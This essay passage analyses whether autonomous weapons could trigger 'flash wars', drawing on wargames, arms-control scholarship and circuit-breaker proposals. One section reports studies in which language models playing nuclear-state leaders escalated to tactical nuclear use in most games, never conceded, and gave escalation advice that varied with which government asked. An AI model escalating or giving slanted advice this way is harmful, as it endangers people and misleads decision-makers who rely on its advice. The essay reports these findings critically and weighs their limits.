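Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He meant that governments should design their forces so that a leader who learns of an accident isn't under pressure to fight. Automation can remove that leader from the process, and critics of autonomous weapons fear that programs reacting to one another could start a war, as they started the flash crash of 2010.

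Scharre, whose account of the Aegis system appeared earlier, calls this a flash war. In a 2018 article for Foreign Policy, he pointed out that regulators can install circuit breakers on an exchange but that battlefields have nothing similar. He makes the same comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, noting that traders can't intervene in milliseconds. He argues that a military that expects its enemy to use machine-speed weapons will feel that it needs them too. According to the Arms Control Association's review of his book *Army of None*, he thinks such fears could be self-fulfilling. Once the weapons face each other, nobody can predict how they will interact, because hostile armies don't test their software together.

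Altmann and Sauer (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, based on Cold War experience and the use of remotely piloted drones. They expect autonomous weapons to spread easily, set off an arms race, and make crises less stable and more likely to escalate. A crisis could start if a drone near a border mistook a glint of sunlight for a missile's exhaust, as Soviet satellites did in 1983, and fired at a drone on the other side that was programmed to fire back.

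In a talk summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz separates the speed of autonomous weapons from the loss of human control over them, two issues that are usually discussed together. Speed weakens deterrence if a country believes it could lose a war in the first few minutes, because it then has a strong reason to strike first. That can happen even if people approve every shot. Loss of control matters more after the shooting starts, because leaders who want to stop may not be able to, even if the weapons are slow.

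In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) listed several ways AI could cause instability, including miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of warfare, and skipping points where people would otherwise stop. He also suggested that these risks may change as militaries gain experience. That seems plausible for accidents, which testing and use tend to reduce, but it is less clear for the fear of losing quickly, since experience might show that the fear is justified.

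The flash-war argument is a persuasive account of what could happen, but it gives little indication of how likely that is, because armies and traders have very different incentives. Trading programs act thousands of times a second because their owners profit from it, whereas armies mostly benefit from not shooting. A commander who sets weapons to answer every provocation instantly takes a risk that a trader doesn't face.

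### What happened in a wargame

In 2020, researchers at RAND led by Yuna Huh Wong published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which included a wargame about a conventional conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. The people playing the decision-makers could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The players had also switched their systems between autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. This is worrying because the same change that signals a certain response also makes accidental escalation worse. Turning up the automation may deter an attack, but it raises the value of a in the chain formula, which lengthens any chain that starts by accident. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal that a president could switch to automatic launch in a crisis, and tell the enemy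 so, would have the same two effects.

Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an enemy wants to calm things down. A ship that turns away, for example, may be offering to end a confrontation or moving into a better position to fire. They thought crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones.

The researchers called the work exploratory and recommended more games. One game can show that a sequence of events is possible and that experienced people don't always see it coming, but not how often it would happen, partly because the players know that nobody will die.

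A few years later CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reported a more controlled set of games, also with human players, all of whom had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied how much the players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies, and they tended to combine several kinds of response, such as diplomatic and economic measures. This suggests that knowing the other side has AI doesn't by itself make people reckless. But the games didn't test what happens when machines on both sides respond without people.

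### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each turn, a model could choose from options ranging from surrender through diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war.

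The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, even when losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it had a deadline, which matters for any system meant to act before time runs out.

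The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler design, giving seven models 400 expert-written scenarios with a choice of actions for each. The models differed noticeably in how readily they recommended escalation. They also often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain in similar situations. If rival governments consulted the same model, its advice might depend on which government asked.

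These results are weak evidence about what real military systems would do, for several reasons:

- The models were playing a part. A model that reads that it leads a nuclear power in a crisis may continue the story as thrillers and strategy books do.
- The researcher chose the options. A ladder with many nuclear rungs invites the player to climb it.
- Both studies used general-purpose models. Phalanx and similar weapons follow fixed rules about speed and course, and no government has said that it lets a chatbot fire missiles.
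- Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and the large differences between models suggest that the next ones may behave differently again.

Payne's study also covered only 21 games, and it didn't test decisions at machine speed, because the models wrote long explanations of their moves. The studies are more useful as a warning about the advice models give. An officer with a few minutes to decide might ask a model to summarise the options, and a model that tends to recommend escalation could influence the decision even though a human makes it.

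### Machines that hold fire

A machine's owner can set it not to shoot back, though people who worry about flash wars sometimes write as though it has to. In the formula, if A never answers B, the chain has at most two actions, however likely B is to answer A. Answering less often also helps. If both sides answer 90% of the time and A alone cuts its rate to 50%, the average chain falls from ten actions to about three and a half. One side can therefore shorten the chain by itself, whereas a trading halt needs an authority over everyone in the market.

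A rule can also limit the size of a response. If each side's software may hit back only 80% as hard as the last blow, the average total falls from ten units to about 3.6, even if both sides still answer 90% of the time. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania recommends automatic circuit breakers for military AI, which would stop a system when events move too fast. Such a breaker would have to hand control to people who can respond later, or it would switch off the defence during a real attack.

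A programmed limit on automated responses may be more reliable than an officer's promise of restraint, which the officer could break out of fear or anger. But the limit is hard to prove to an enemy, who would have to inspect the software, and an enemy who believes the limit is real may exploit it. If one side announces that its drones never fire back, the other can shoot them down one by one. Announcing a limit on the size of the response, rather than a refusal to respond, avoids some of this problem.

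People are sometimes better at restraint than any rule written in advance. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate. The United States used cyberattacks instead. A machine authorized to retaliate at once would have bombed Iran unless someone had thought to give it a rule against answering the loss of an uncrewed aircraft with bombs.

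Some evidence suggests that such a rule would match what officers want. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames and surveys to compare how militaries respond to losing drones and to losing crewed aircraft, and The Forge reports that losing drones drew milder retaliation. The Forge's own paper concludes, more gloomily, that leaders take more risks with drones because none of their people will die. Both could be true, since drones might make each reply less likely but the first provocation more likely. The total effect would then depend on which change was larger.

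Schelling wrote that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if the danger makes its passengers more careful. Similarly, governments that know their machines could start a conflict might keep the machines further apart or avoid small clashes altogether. This supports publicising the risk but hardly justifies increasing it.

Historians know of no war that began because automated defences set each other off. Phalanx has been in service since about 1980 without such an accident, but this is limited reassurance because Phalanx guns on hostile ships can't trigger each other unless the ships are very close. The flash-war argument concerns weapons on both sides that can reach the other side, and there have been few of those. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) describes a slower kind of harm, in which automation leaves armies with unmanageable administrative complexity and contributes to overlooked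 suffering in long, limited conflicts. It also recounts repeated disappointments with military AI, which are a reason to doubt that fully automatic armies will arrive on schedule.

### Defence at home and action abroad

The probability that B answers A depends heavily on what B can see of A's response, and on whether it does B any harm.

| A's automatic response | Where it takes effect | What B sees |
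|---|---|---|
| Isolating an infected computer | A's own network | At most, a spying program that stops reporting |
| Shooting down a missile near a ship | Around the ship | The loss of a missile that B fired |
| Launching bombers on a warning | At first, A's own airspace | Perhaps the start of an attack |
| Attacking the computer an intrusion came from | Another country's network | An attack |
| Bombing the base a drone came from | B's territory | An attack |

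In the first case B has almost nothing to answer. If b is 5%, a false alarm leads on average to 1.1 actions, even if A would answer B 90% of the time. Isolation is therefore fairly safe internationally, even when it is expensive for the company. The Israeli exchange of 2018 fits this pattern. Shooting down the drone over Israel provoked no reply, whereas bombing the base in Syria led to the loss of an Israeli aircraft and a bigger raid.

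An action at home can alarm an enemy if it looks like preparation for war. In Schelling's example of civil defence, shelters work best if people are in them before the missiles come, but a government that orders its population underground may appear to be about to attack. Bombers use up fuel and tire their crews once they take off. Calling them back leaves a country less ready than before they left, so its leaders may feel pressure to use them instead. If both sides are on high alert, neither wants to stand down first, so Schelling suggested that governments plan in advance how they would stand down together, perhaps with observers to confirm it.

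Missile defence is harder to classify. Schelling thought in 1966 that interceptors around cities would alarm an enemy less than shelters would, because the interceptors would stay in place and fire only at objects overhead. He also saw that they could make a first strike more tempting. A system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit, so its owner might expect to get away with striking first. Golden Dome's planned space interceptors lack even the advantage of staying in place, since they would hit rockets rising over another country.

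The choice between protecting one's own systems and striking back is clearest in computer networks. In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper, Wilson and Donnelly note that software for quarantining machines and patching flaws already exists, and they describe fully autonomous cyberwar between AI systems as a serious global risk but not a current capability. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 came close on the attacking side, since AI agents ran it from start to finish, but Hugging Face defended only its own systems. If it had used software that struck back, like the planned MonsterMind program, the counterattack might have hit someone else's computers, and their defences could have counterattacked in turn.

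A defender who stays inside its own network can't shut down the server that is sending the attack, so it has to keep blocking the traffic for as long as the attacker keeps trying. That limitation is usually worth accepting for a machine that acts within seconds and may be wrong about who is responsible, and people can decide later whether to go after the server.
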